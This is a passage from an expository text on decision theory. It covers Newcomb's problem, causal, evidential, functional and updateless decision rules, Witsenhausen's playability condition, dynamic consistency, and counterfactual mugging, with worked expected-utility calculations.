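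Half the students had to rely on memory, and the number of maps made it hard for them to tell whether they had seen one before. For the other half, the computer randomly assigned the two urns to the two intersections, so even a perfect memory wouldn't have helped. Ten of the maps had their highest payoff at the second exit, like the driver's. On these maps, the average probability of continuing in the action stage was 69 per cent of the planned probability in the memory version and 85 per cent in the random version. The average was lower than planned on all ten maps in each of four variations of the experiment, and 37 of these 40 differences were statistically significant at the 10 per cent level.

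One map had payoffs of 0, 40 and 10, in the same proportions as the driver's. In one variation of the memory version, students planned to continue with probability 0.78 but chose 0.44 in the later action stage. That change could be reasonable even on Aumann and colleagues' view, because someone who expects to continue more than two-thirds of the time at the other intersection should exit at this one. But this can't explain the drop on the map with payoffs of 20, 50 and 30, where the best plan is to continue with probability 0.75. Students in the same variation planned only 0.63, so by the same reasoning they should have continued more often in the action stage, but they chose 0.42.

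However, the students may not have been reconsidering their policies as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver does. In half the sessions they also had to guess which intersection they were at. Those who guessed the second were more likely to exit, even in the random version, where the guess was no better than a coin toss. They seem to have acted partly as if they knew their guesses were right. On another map, exiting was worth 50 at the first intersection and 10 at the second, while passing both was worth 30. The best policy is to always exit, and in the planning stage students gave continuing an average probability of only 2 per cent. In the action stage this rose to 23 per cent, as we would expect if some of them chose as though they knew they had already passed the first intersection.

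## What if the world contains copies or predictions of the agent?

The absentminded driver's two choices matched because he couldn't tell the intersections apart. An agent's choice can also match something outside her, such as a prediction someone made yesterday or the output of another machine running the same program. The neighbour with the sprinkler was one example. Connections like these are part of a problem's configuration.

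### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description, a player has a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take one box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Suppose she knows that he is right 99 per cent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two.

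| | He predicted one box | He predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we treat dollars as utilities and use the probability of each prediction *given* her choice, one box is far better:

EU(one) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

But the predictor has already acted, and nothing she does now will change what is in the boxes. Let q be her probability that the million is in the box. If q is the same whatever she takes, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 for every value of q.

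Neither side has made a mistake in arithmetic. They agree on the two options, the four amounts and the figure of 99 per cent, and they agree that the prediction came first. They disagree about which probabilities to put above the columns. We can make the disagreement disappear from the calculation by choosing different columns:

| | The prediction is right (0.99) | The prediction is wrong (0.01) |
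|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

These columns also cover every possibility without overlapping, and their probabilities are the same for both options. The ordinary formula now gives 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, and neither row is better in both columns. A defender of taking both boxes will object that we can't use these columns, because once the box is full or empty, the agent's choice determines whether the prediction is right. Answering this objection requires knowing what depends on what, and neither table includes that information.

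With these amounts, taking one box comes out ahead in the first calculation as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) argue in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that problems with this structure are therefore fairly common, since employers predict whether their staff are trustworthy and usually do better than chance. They also cite a 2009 survey of philosophers, with 931 responses, in which 31.4 per cent favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured one.

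### The evidential, causal and functional rules

Everitt and colleagues write down the two calculations as general rules. Their model has a hidden state s, an action a and an outcome e. The hidden state includes whatever the predictor knew about the player, and so also what he put in the box. It can influence both her action and the outcome:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

The *evidential rule* treats the action as evidence about the hidden state. It selects the action that maximises

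sum over s of P(s | a) × [sum over e of P(e | s, a) × U(e)]

The *causal rule* uses the unconditional probability of the state instead:

sum over s of P(s) × [sum over e of P(e | s, a) × U(e)]

We get the second formula by setting the action by hand, as we did from outside the five-and-ten problem. We call this an *intervention* and write it do(a). The factor P(a | s) then drops out, so we can no longer infer anything about s from the action.

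Everitt and colleagues give a second example because the first, in which taking one box makes most players rich, may suggest that the evidential rule is better. In the second, a parasite makes its hosts ill and fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Suppose petting the kitten is worth 1, having the parasite is worth −10, and 20 per cent of people have it. Of those with the parasite, 80 per cent would pet the kitten, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. The chance of having the parasite is then 0.33 for those who pet the kitten and 0.08 for those who don't.

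| | Evidential rule | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | 1 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.3 | 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 |
| Leave it alone | −0.08 × 10 = −0.8 | −0.2 × 10 = −2 |

The evidential rule recommends leaving the kitten alone. This seems wrong, because the agent either has the parasite already or doesn't.

The causal rule can do badly when the world contains copies of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic programs, each of which can cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. Under the causal rule, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so both programs defect and get 1 each. But identical programs can't choose differently, so each would have got 2 by cooperating.

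The *functional rule* belongs to functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. It also uses an intervention, but on the agent's decision procedure instead of her action. Let F be the function that the procedure computes and x its input. The rule selects the a that maximises

sum over s of P(s | do(F(x) = a)) × [sum over e of P(e | s, a) × U(e)]

Schwarz says that an agent who follows this rule asks what would happen if A were the right choice according to her theory, not what would happen if she chose A. Setting F(x) to "cooperate" sets it for both copies, so she compares 2 with 1. If Newcomb's predictor based his prediction on the player's procedure, setting F(x) to "one box" makes it 99 per cent likely that the million is there. But the parasite doesn't depend on F, so P(s | do(F(x) = a)) equals P(s), and the agent can pet the kitten.

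| | Newcomb's problem | Identical programs | Kitten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential rule | one box | cooperate | leave it alone |
| Causal rule | both boxes | defect | pet it |
| Functional rule | one box | cooperate | pet it |

One defence of the evidential rule is that an agent who knows herself well enough already has the evidence her action would provide. If the parasite works by producing an urge to pet kittens, and she has noticed the urge, then she learns nothing new by petting the kitten. Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which this defence fails. A program that trades on the stock market believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He demands $100 million if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse,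 and he explains all this in his message. A program that follows the evidential rule pays, since paying is proof that there is no scandal. But the scandal is equally likely whether the program is one that pays or one that refuses. A program that pays therefore loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses only 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that Savage's model is incomplete for such cases. It needs a probability for each outcome given each action, and it works equally well with P(e | a) or P(e | do(a)). The specification would therefore have to include whether to act evidentially, causally or in some other way. We could instead specify the whole structure, including the hidden state and the direction of each influence, and treat the three rules as decision procedures that use different parts of it. This seems better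 because we can then compare the rules on the same problem.

The philosopher David Lewis kept Savage's unconditional probabilities by changing the states. His states are *dependency hypotheses*, each a full description of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. In Newcomb's problem there are two, "the million is there whatever I take" and "the box is empty whatever I take". With these as columns, the player should take both boxes. Lewis's definition also rules out the columns "right" and "wrong", but only by building the causal answer into what counts as a state, so someone who favours one box has no reason to accept the definition.

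The functional rule needs more information than the other two. Suppose one predictor runs the player's program, while another looks for a gene that 99 per cent of one-boxers have and 99 per cent of two-boxers lack. The table and the conditional probabilities are the same, and in neither case does the player's choice cause the prediction. Under the evidential rule she takes one box in both cases, and under the causal rule she takes two. Under the functional rule she takes one box if the predictor ran her program and two if he looked for the gene. So whether these are one problem or two depends on which rule we apply.

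It also matters who is choosing, and when. A defender of the causal rule can agree that it would be better to become someone who takes one box before the predictor makes his prediction, while insisting that the agent should take both boxes afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about the two programs. An engineer who can rewrite one copy just before it acts should make it defect, but an engineer who writes the program before anyone copies it should make it cooperate, because her choice settles what both copies do. These recommendations don't conflict, because the two engineers have different options.

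### The world as a program

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009), a contributor to LessWrong, takes the position of someone designing a decision procedure S, and uses no causal graphs. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of Z. The most direct consequence is that every program that calls S with input X receives Y. The choice of Y also has logical consequences. If another procedure always returns the same output as S, a program that calls that procedure with input X will receive Y too, even though S appears nowhere in that program.

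Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that calls S. The *execution history* of a program is the record of everything that happens when it runs, and the agent's preferences are a utility function on such histories. We can write Newcomb's problem in this form:

1. Run S on a description of the problem and record its output as the prediction.
2. Draw a number from 1 to 100. If it is 1, reverse the prediction.
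3. Put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction is "one box".
4. Run S on the same description and pay the player what she takes.

The program pays $990,000 on average if S returns "one box" and $11,000 if S returns "both boxes". Once we have the program, we can calculate these figures without asking whether the choice causes the prediction or is only evidence for it. But whoever wrote the program chose to put S in the first step. If the predictor looks for a gene instead, the program should begin by drawing the gene at random, and S should appear only in the last step. The dispute then becomes how to translate a story into a program, and Dai describes faithful translation as an open problem.

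An agent may not know which program it lives in, so Dai allows a list of programs P₁, P₂ and so on. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the resulting theory formally. Let E be a list with one execution history for each program, and let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that these are the histories that would occur if S returned Y on input X. The agent chooses the output with the highest value of

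EU(Y) = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition". He needs it because even an agent with the full text of a program can't always work out what the program will do. Neither he nor McAllister explains how to construct M. It serves the same purpose as do(F(x) = a) in the functional rule, which also requires us to imagine a fixed function returning something it doesn't return. The functional rule is meant to make sense of this with causal graphs. According to a remark by Soares on LessWrong's page *updateless decision theory*, Dai doesn't endorse using them here, and would prefer to condition on the output using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about logic.

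This is *updateless decision theory*, whose first version is now called UDT1. The procedure uses X to identify which calls its output will affect, but never to revise the probabilities of the programs. In simple cases it gives the same result as updating would. Dai imagines a program that draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white, and calls S before each draw to get the probability of red. The score rewards accurate probabilities. If the first ball is red, S does best on average, over all the orders in which the balls might come out, by answering 4/9, which is also the conditional probability that the next ball is red.

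### Two copies with different labels

Dai later found a case in which UDT1 can fail, which he describes again in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a collection of his mailing list messages. Someone copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

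Copy 1 considers what would happen if S returned A on input 1. That depends on what S returns on input 2, which could differ because the inputs differ. Suppose the mathematical intuition assigns a probability of 0.9 to the two outputs matching, because the copies reason alike. Then A and B are each worth 0.1 × $10 = $1. If S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies return A and get nothing.

Dai's improved version, UDT1.1, chooses a complete policy before looking at the input. McAllister's formula becomes

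EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a mapping from inputs to outputs. Here there are four:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies are equally good, but the tie does no harm. Both copies do the same calculation with the same tie-breaking rule, so both choose the second row. Each copy looks at its number only after choosing, and then copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

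A UDT1 agent could succeed too, if its mathematical intuition happened to assign a high probability to S returning B on input 2. Copy 1 would then choose A. But the designer who supplied that intuition would already have solved the problem for the agent.

The labels help only because they put the copies in different information sets, since they contain no information about the payoffs. Without labels, any policy that doesn't randomise gives both copies the same output and earns nothing. The best the copies can do is toss separate coins, which earns them $5 each on average. So two descriptions that differ only in whether the copies are numbered describe different problems.

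A complete policy doesn't always determine the outcome, because the time a procedure takes can also matter, as it did with the two mail-sorting programs. In another of Dai's examples, Newcomb's predictor runs an exact simulation of the player for 10^100 steps and fills the box only if the simulation has returned "one box" by then. The player may take up to 10^200 steps. A player whose procedure chooses one box after 10^150 steps finds it empty, although a faster procedure with the same policy would get the million. Dai proposed a further version, UDT2, in which the agent chooses which program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. He didn't work it out precisely, and he later wrote that he wasn't very happy with it.

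### Exactly one result for every policy

A causal graph or a program has to say what happens when the agent acts. A story in words may fail to, and the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen gave a test for this in the 1970s. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2024), in *Games in Product Form*, present his model. It treats every decision as having its own decision-maker, so a person who acts twice counts as two. It has three ingredients:

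- a set of states of nature, written Ω
- a set of actions for each decision
- an *information field* for each decision, which specifies what that decision can depend on

Witsenhausen's *configuration space* is the set of all combinations of a state of nature and one action for each decision, including combinations that could never occur. So far, we have used "configuration" differently, to mean the connections in a problem. In his model, those connections are in the information fields, and in the payoffs if we add them.

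In a finite problem, an information field is a partition of the configuration space. A policy for a decision must give the same action at any two points in the same cell. A decision's information may depend on nature and on other decisions, but not on the action the decision-maker is about to take. If ω is the state of nature, u is the full list of actions and λₐ is the policy for decision a, the actions must satisfy

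uₐ = λₐ(ω, u) for every decision a

Witsenhausen requires these equations to have exactly one solution for every state of nature and every choice of policies. Heymann and colleagues call a model with this property *playable*.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob each choose left or right. If Alice sees Bob's choice and Bob sees nothing, Bob's policy fixes his action and Alice's policy then fixes hers, so there is always exactly one solution. If each sees the other's choice, there may be more than one solution or none. When each copies the other, "both left" and "both right" are solutions. When Alice copies Bob and Bob does the opposite of Alice, there is no solution.

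A game can meet the requirement even if no player can act first. In a game that Heymann and colleagues describe, Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each holds out either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. If two hands meet, the third player hears a clap. Each player's policy depends on whether they hear a clap, and every set of policies leads to exactly one arrangement of hands. But nobody can start, because each player would need to know what the others have done, so we can't draw the game as a tree.

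Witsenhausen did not design his model for Newcomb's problem, but we can apply the definition there by treating the predictor's filling of the box as a second decision. In the original version the player sees nothing. Let nature determine whether the predictor makes a mistake, and let his information be nature's state and her action. Her policy fixes her action, and her action and nature then fix the contents of the box, so there is always exactly one result. (A defender of the causal rule would rather make the prediction part of the state of nature. That version passes the test as well, so Witsenhausen's requirement doesn't favour either side.)

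Now suppose both boxes are transparent, so the player can see whether the million is there before she chooses. A natural way to describe a perfect predictor is that the large box is full exactly when she in fact takes one box. Her action then depends on the contents, and the contents depend on her action, as with Alice and Bob when each saw the other's choice. She has four policies:

- If she always takes one box, the box is full and she gets $1,000,000.
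- If she always takes both, the large box is empty and she gets $1,000.
- If she takes one box when it is full and both when it is empty, there are two consistent results. Either the box is full and she takes it alone, or it is empty and she takes both.
- If she takes both when the box is full and one when it is empty, there is no consistent result. A full box would lead her to take both, so it should have been empty. An empty box would lead her to take one, so it should have been full.

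The description therefore fails Witsenhausen's requirement. We can't calculate an expected utility for the third policy without adding a probability for each of its results, and the fourth has no result to evaluate. Making the predictor less reliable doesn't solve this, because whenever he makes a mistake, the box is full exactly when she takes both, so the third policy has no consistent result and the fourth has two.

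We can remove the defect by changing what the predictor asks. Suppose he asks only what she *would* do on seeing a full box, and fills the box if she would take it alone. Her policy determines the answer whether or not she ever sees a full box. We can represent his question as an extra run of her procedure with a full box as input. This run fixes the contents, and then the contents and her policy fix what she takes. Every policy has exactly one result, provided that both runs use the same policy. As a world program, this takes three lines: run S on "the box is full", fill the box accordingly, and run S on what the player sees. We couldn't write the first description as a program, because the line that fills the box would need the output of the line after it.

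The predictor could equally well ask what she would do on seeing an *empty* box. This also gives every policy one result, but not always the same one:

| Policy | He asks about a full box | He asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |

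In the first version, a player who follows the causal rule would take both boxes if she saw the million, since that is worth $1,000 more. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so she gets only $1,000. A player who follows the functional rule compares the million with the $1,000 she would get if her procedure returned "both boxes" on seeing a full box, so she takes only the large box. In the second version, the best policy is to take both boxes when the large box is full and only the large box when it is empty. This is the worst policy in the first version. Someone who hears only that a perfect predictor fills the box for people who take one box can't tell which version she is playing.

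## Does an agent face the same problem after it learns something?

A player who sees $1 million in a transparent box can get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, even if her best policy before she looked was to take only that box. Whether she should keep to that policy depends partly on whether she faces a new decision problem after seeing the million.

On what we can call the *fresh-start view*, an agent faces a new problem whenever she learns something, and she should solve it with the beliefs she then holds. On the *whole-tree view*, the problem is the entire tree of things she might observe and do, and at later moments she only carries out a policy. When Ann hears a sunny forecast, on the fresh-start view she has a new table in which the chance of rain is 0.08 instead of 0.3. On the whole-tree view, she still has the problem she had at breakfast and only has to look up the action her policy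 assigns to "sunny".

### When the two views agree

For Ann, both views lead to the same choice. If f is a policy and f(e) is the action it assigns to forecast e, then

EU(f) = sum over e of P(e) × EU(f(e) | e)

| Forecast | Probability | EU of taking the umbrella | EU of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sunny" | 0.535 | 7.92 | 9.16 |
| "Cloudy" | 0.215 | 7.65 | 6.51 |
| "Rainy" | 0.25 | 7.28 | 2.80 |

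Ann's action after "sunny" affects only the first row, so the best policy contains the best action for each forecast. She can find that action at breakfast or after she hears the forecast.

An agent is *dynamically consistent* when her plan for a later moment matches what she will choose at that moment. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* lists conditions under which we might expect this. Her basic desires must not change, she must update by conditional probability and know that she does, and she must know that she will choose rationally at every later point. Schwarz mentions the absentminded driver as a case where beliefs change in a way that causes trouble. The formula also assumes that what she gets after one observation doesn't depend on what she would have done after another, which may be false if someone is predicting her behavior.

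### Keeping a plan

The economist Peter Hammond gave an example of an agent whose desires do change. Lotito uses it in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* to introduce three kinds of chooser. Someone is thinking of trying an addictive drug. She would most like to take it for a while and then stop. Her second choice is never to start, and her last is to become an addict. But once she has started, she will prefer to carry on.

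A *naive* chooser does whatever looks best at each moment. She starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later, rules out any plan she wouldn't carry out, and chooses the best remaining one, so she never starts. A *resolute* chooser makes the plan she likes best and keeps to it even when she would rather not, so she starts and then stops. Professor Procrastinate's choice has the same structure, and Hedden advised him to be sophisticated.

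The drug changes its user's preferences, so even a defender of the whole-tree view might say that the user has a new problem once she is addicted. This is harder to say when an agent's preferences stay the same and she only learns how a risk turned out.

### Risks that are already over

Lotito describes an example of this kind that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. A woman will draw one ball at 9.00. If it is orange, she gets a fixed prize. If it is white, she chooses at 9.05 between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8.55 she has to announce what she will choose if the ball is white.

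If an orange ball also pays $1 million, announcing the safe option guarantees her $1 million, so she faces Allais's first choice with the prizes doubled. If an orange ball pays nothing, she faces his second choice, between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Someone with the common preferences will announce the safe option in the first case and the gamble in the second.

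At 9.05, with a white ball in her hand, she has the same two options in both versions. If she considers only what can still happen, she will choose the same option in both, and so she will act against one of her announcements.

Hammond thought an agent should consider only what lies ahead. He called this *consequentialism*, though it is not the ethical theory of that name. It requires an agent to make the same choice whenever she faces the same remaining decision tree, whatever larger tree it belongs to. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) restates his result. Suppose an agent's choices in every tree maximise a single continuous ranking of lotteries, in which better chances of more money always rank higher. If she is also a consequentialist, she must maximise expected utility.

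The main step is short. Suppose she would choose lottery p over lottery q. Now put that choice in a larger tree, where she reaches it with probability a and otherwise gets r. A consequentialist still chooses p. Seen from the start of the larger tree, she has preferred

a chance a of p, otherwise r

to

a chance a of q, otherwise r

This is the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. It is also a form of *separability*, the principle that how we rank what might happen in one event shouldn't depend on what would have happened in another.

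In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Machina replied that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Someone who rejects separability before the draw has no reason to accept it afterwards. For her, a risk she has already faced is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" (quoted in Gul and Lantto), but it is still relevant. At 9.05 Machina's agent still compares the full lotteries she compared at 8.55, including the 89 per cent chance of an orange ball, so she does what she announced. Lotito considers this substantially equivalent to being resolute.

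Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, asks whether it is irrational to reject separability and look only ahead. She imagines an agent, Frieda, who prefers the safe million at 9.05. In the version where orange pays nothing, Frieda prefers the gamble at 8.55, so she would pay a fee then to bind herself to it. The fee looks like a sure loss, because she could have had the gamble free by choosing it at 9.05.

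Thoma replies with a dilemma. If Frieda cares about uncertain prospects for their own sake, she really wants the guaranteed million at 9.05, and we can't show that she is irrational to take it. If she cares about prospects only as a means to money, nothing she wants prevents her from keeping to her plan, so she doesn't need to pay the fee. What she cares about also affects whether she has the same problem at both times. At 8.55 no announcement could get her a guaranteed million, so if she cares about prospects for their own sake, her options at 9.05 are new, even though the two acts have the same names.

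### Machina's mother

Machina's best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat. She would be equally happy for her daughter or her son to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* attributes the example to both Machina and a 1967 paper by Peter Diamond, and uses it to show that wanting to be fair in advance conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition. If the treat is worth 10 to her whichever child gets it, the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, so an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent.

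Suppose she tosses the coin and her daughter wins. Her son points out that she can still give the treat to his sister, give it to him, or toss a coin. She had the same options before the first toss, and she preferred to toss. If she considers only what lies ahead, she has to toss again. Whichever child loses can repeat the argument after every toss, so neither will ever get the treat.

The son's argument fails if we look at the children's chances before the first toss:

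| Mother's policy | Daughter's chance | Son's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Toss once and accept the result | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Toss again only if the daughter wins | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Toss twice whoever wins, and accept the second result | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A second toss is fair only if the mother would also have tossed again if her son had won the first, so she can't tell whether it is fair without knowing what she would have done in that case.

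Gul and Lantto propose a weaker requirement than Hammond's, which the mother also violates. If all of an agent's options at a later choice were available at the start, and one of them was the best she could have had, choosing it must still be optimal. They reason that she can't be disappointed, because the best option is still there, and she can't be elated, because nothing new is on offer. The toss was the mother's best option and is still available, so under this rule tossing again must still be optimal for her.

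They show that, for the kind of agent in their version of Hammond's theorem, this requirement is equivalent to another about combining plans. For example, suppose a commuter thinks it equally good to drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, or to take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. Driving if it rains and walking if it's sunny must then be just as good. The mother's preferences violate this requirement. She is equally happy with "heads for my daughter, tails for my son" and the reverse, but combining the heads part of the first plan with the tails part of the second gives her daughter the treat however the coin lands, which she doesn't think is as good.

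Gul and Lantto's requirement permits some violations of expected utility theory, but not the mother's. They suggest that her case is more about fairness than rational behaviour under uncertainty, and may therefore matter less to their theory. That may justify leaving her case out of a theory about money, but it doesn't settle whether her options after the toss are the same as those she had before.

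We could also use Maurice's defence and describe the outcomes in more detail. Suppose the mother assigns a utility of 10 to a treat that goes to the winner of a single fair toss, 8 to one that she gives away without a toss, and 6 to one that goes to a child who lost the first toss. At the start, tossing is worth 10 and giving the treat away is worth 8. After her daughter wins, handing it over is worth 10 and tossing again is worth at most 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. She therefore maximises expected utility by handing it over rather than tossing again. On this description, her son is wrong to say that she has the same options as before, because no child had won or lost anything before the first toss.

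### Counterfactual mugging

The mother's choice after heads matters to her choice after tails only because she cares about fairness. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the two outcomes of a coin toss are connected even for an agent who cares only about money. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails.

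Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth 0. Once she knows that the coin came up tails, paying costs her $100 and gets her nothing. Nesov rules out some easy reasons to pay. She will never meet Omega again, and there is no parallel world in which the coin came up heads and someone like her collects the money.

The agreement between the two views breaks down here because her action on tails affects the payoff on heads:

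EU(f) = 0.5 × (payoff on heads, given f(tails)) + 0.5 × (payoff on tails, given f(tails))

When she updates on tails, she drops the first term, even though that term also depends on what she is about to do. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, describes this in terms of which problems are fair to an agent. An agent that updates can expect to do well when its payoff depends only on how it responds to what it actually observes. An updateless agent can also do well when its payoff depends on how it would respond to other observations.

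A resolute chooser would pay if she had planned to. Nesov points out that someone who knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused. But his agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she has no plan to keep. An updateless agent, such as one using Dai's UDT1.1, doesn't need an earlier plan, because when Omega asks, it can work out which policy is best according to its prior.

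### Does a good policy justify the act?

A commenter on Nesov's post argues that the agent should pay. Suppose Omega had instead told her that the coin came up heads, and that she would have received $10,000 if she were someone who pays on tails. She would then wish she were. Before the toss, both messages are equally likely, so she should want to be someone who pays on tails, which means paying when tails comes up.

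Another commenter objects that this isn't her situation. The coin has landed, she is on the losing side, and paying won't improve her chances of getting anything. The more general objection is that the best policy to have can differ from the best thing to do now. On this view, being a payer is the best policy when both sides of the coin are considered, but in a world where the coin came up tails, the best thing to do is keep the $100. Defenders of taking both boxes make the same distinction in Newcomb's problem.

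The reply to this objection is that the agent can't act on both answers. Omega bases the reward on what it predicts she will do when she hears "tails", not on which policy she approves of. If she endorses paying but would then refuse, she gets nothing on heads. A contract could have kept the two questions apart by binding her to pay regardless of what she later thought best. Without one, as Nesov remarks, only the way she thinks protects her $100.

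This answer shows that anyone who wants the $4,950 has to be willing to lose $100, but not that someone who already knows the coin came up tails should still care about what would have happened on heads. Both sides accept both calculations, so more arithmetic won't settle the matter. The question is easier for a programmer who writes the agent's code before the toss. She should write a program that pays, because the outcome is still undecided.

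Refusing looks worse in a symmetrical version of the problem, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other side. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 every time, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. But an agent who follows the evidential rule will still pay after updating if she thinks she would make the same choice on either side of the coin. The case is therefore an objection to combining updating with the causal rule, not to updating alone.

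### What belongs in the prior?

The figure of $4,950 is calculated from an unusual state of information, in which the agent is certain that Omega is playing this game but doesn't know how the coin landed. She was never in that state, because she learned about the game and the coin's result at the same time. An updateless agent therefore has to decide how far back her prior should go.

A commenter on Nesov's post shows why this matters by inventing No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent's prior includes both Omega and No-mega, a policy of paying is worth 4,950 × P(Omega) and one of refusing is worth 10,000 × P(No-mega). Paying is better only if No-mega is less than about half as likely as Omega.

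An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that it has met Omega, because that would use an observation to revise the prior, which the agent refuses to do when it sees tails. A better reply in the same discussion is that the prior itself should make No-mega much less likely, since a world with Omega in it is already strange and one that also has No-mega watching is stranger. This may be right, but then the case for paying depends on a judgement about which strange worlds are likely, and the story of the coin gives no basis for that judgement.

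In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, also from 2009, Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega says the digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid if it were even.

Suppose the planner gives an odd digit a probability of q. Paying then has an expected value of 10,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars, which is positive when q is above about 0.01. A planner who hasn't worked out the digit might set q at 0.5, which gives $4,950, as before. A planner who knows all of mathematics sets q at 0 and refuses. The two planners have the same options and utilities, agree about every physical fact, and differ only in how much calculation they have done.

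Omega's prediction is also harder to define for a digit than for a coin, because the coin could have landed the other way but the digit could not have been odd. Nesov suggests that Omega finds the part of the agent's program that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces its result with the opposite answer, and runs the rest. A commenter objects that there is no objective fact about what someone would do "if 1 was even", so the prediction depends on how Omega was built. Nesov accepts that such a change would be much harder to make for 1, since the fact that 1 is odd affects so much of an agent's thinking. The commenter notes that the difficulty disappears if Omega asks what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even, because Omega can then run the agent's program on that message.

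*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) discusses how long an updateless agent should keep acting on its original uncertainty about mathematics. A programmer who thinks today that the digit is equally likely to be even or odd will want her program to pay, even after it has proved that the digit is even. But that fact may then be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4, and it will be paying for the sake of a world it knows is impossible. The post suggests that consistency may require the program to keep a fixed "logical prior" forever, and describes this conclusion as startling.

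One commenter on the post suggests a sensible limit. If the fact had been as simple as 1 = 1, the programmer would have known it too and would never have wanted the program to pay. On this account, the prior should contain whatever mathematics the planner had worked out when she chose the policy. This is clear enough when a programmer did choose the policy, but if nobody programmed the agent with such bets in mind, no particular moment determines which mathematics its prior should contain.

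No one has a satisfactory theory of such priors either. In ordinary probability theory, anything that follows from a statement with probability 1 also has probability 1, so someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic can't consistently give a probability of 0.5 to the digit being odd. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a method that scores each mathematical theory by its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency test, then gives each statement the score of the highest-scoring theory that includes it. The method has problems when Omega has to evaluate what the agent would do if the digit were different.

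We can avoid the problem by asking how Omega chooses the digit, as *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* proposes. If Omega picks a place in pi at random from a range where half the digits are odd, even a planner who knows all of mathematics should set q at 0.5, because she doesn't know which place it will pick. If Omega instead uses the first digit of some enormous power, small digits are more common by Benford's law, so the chance of an odd one is about 0.61 and the policy of paying is worth about $6,050. In both cases the planner is uncertain about an ordinary physical fact, Omega's choice.

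### Which differences make a new problem?

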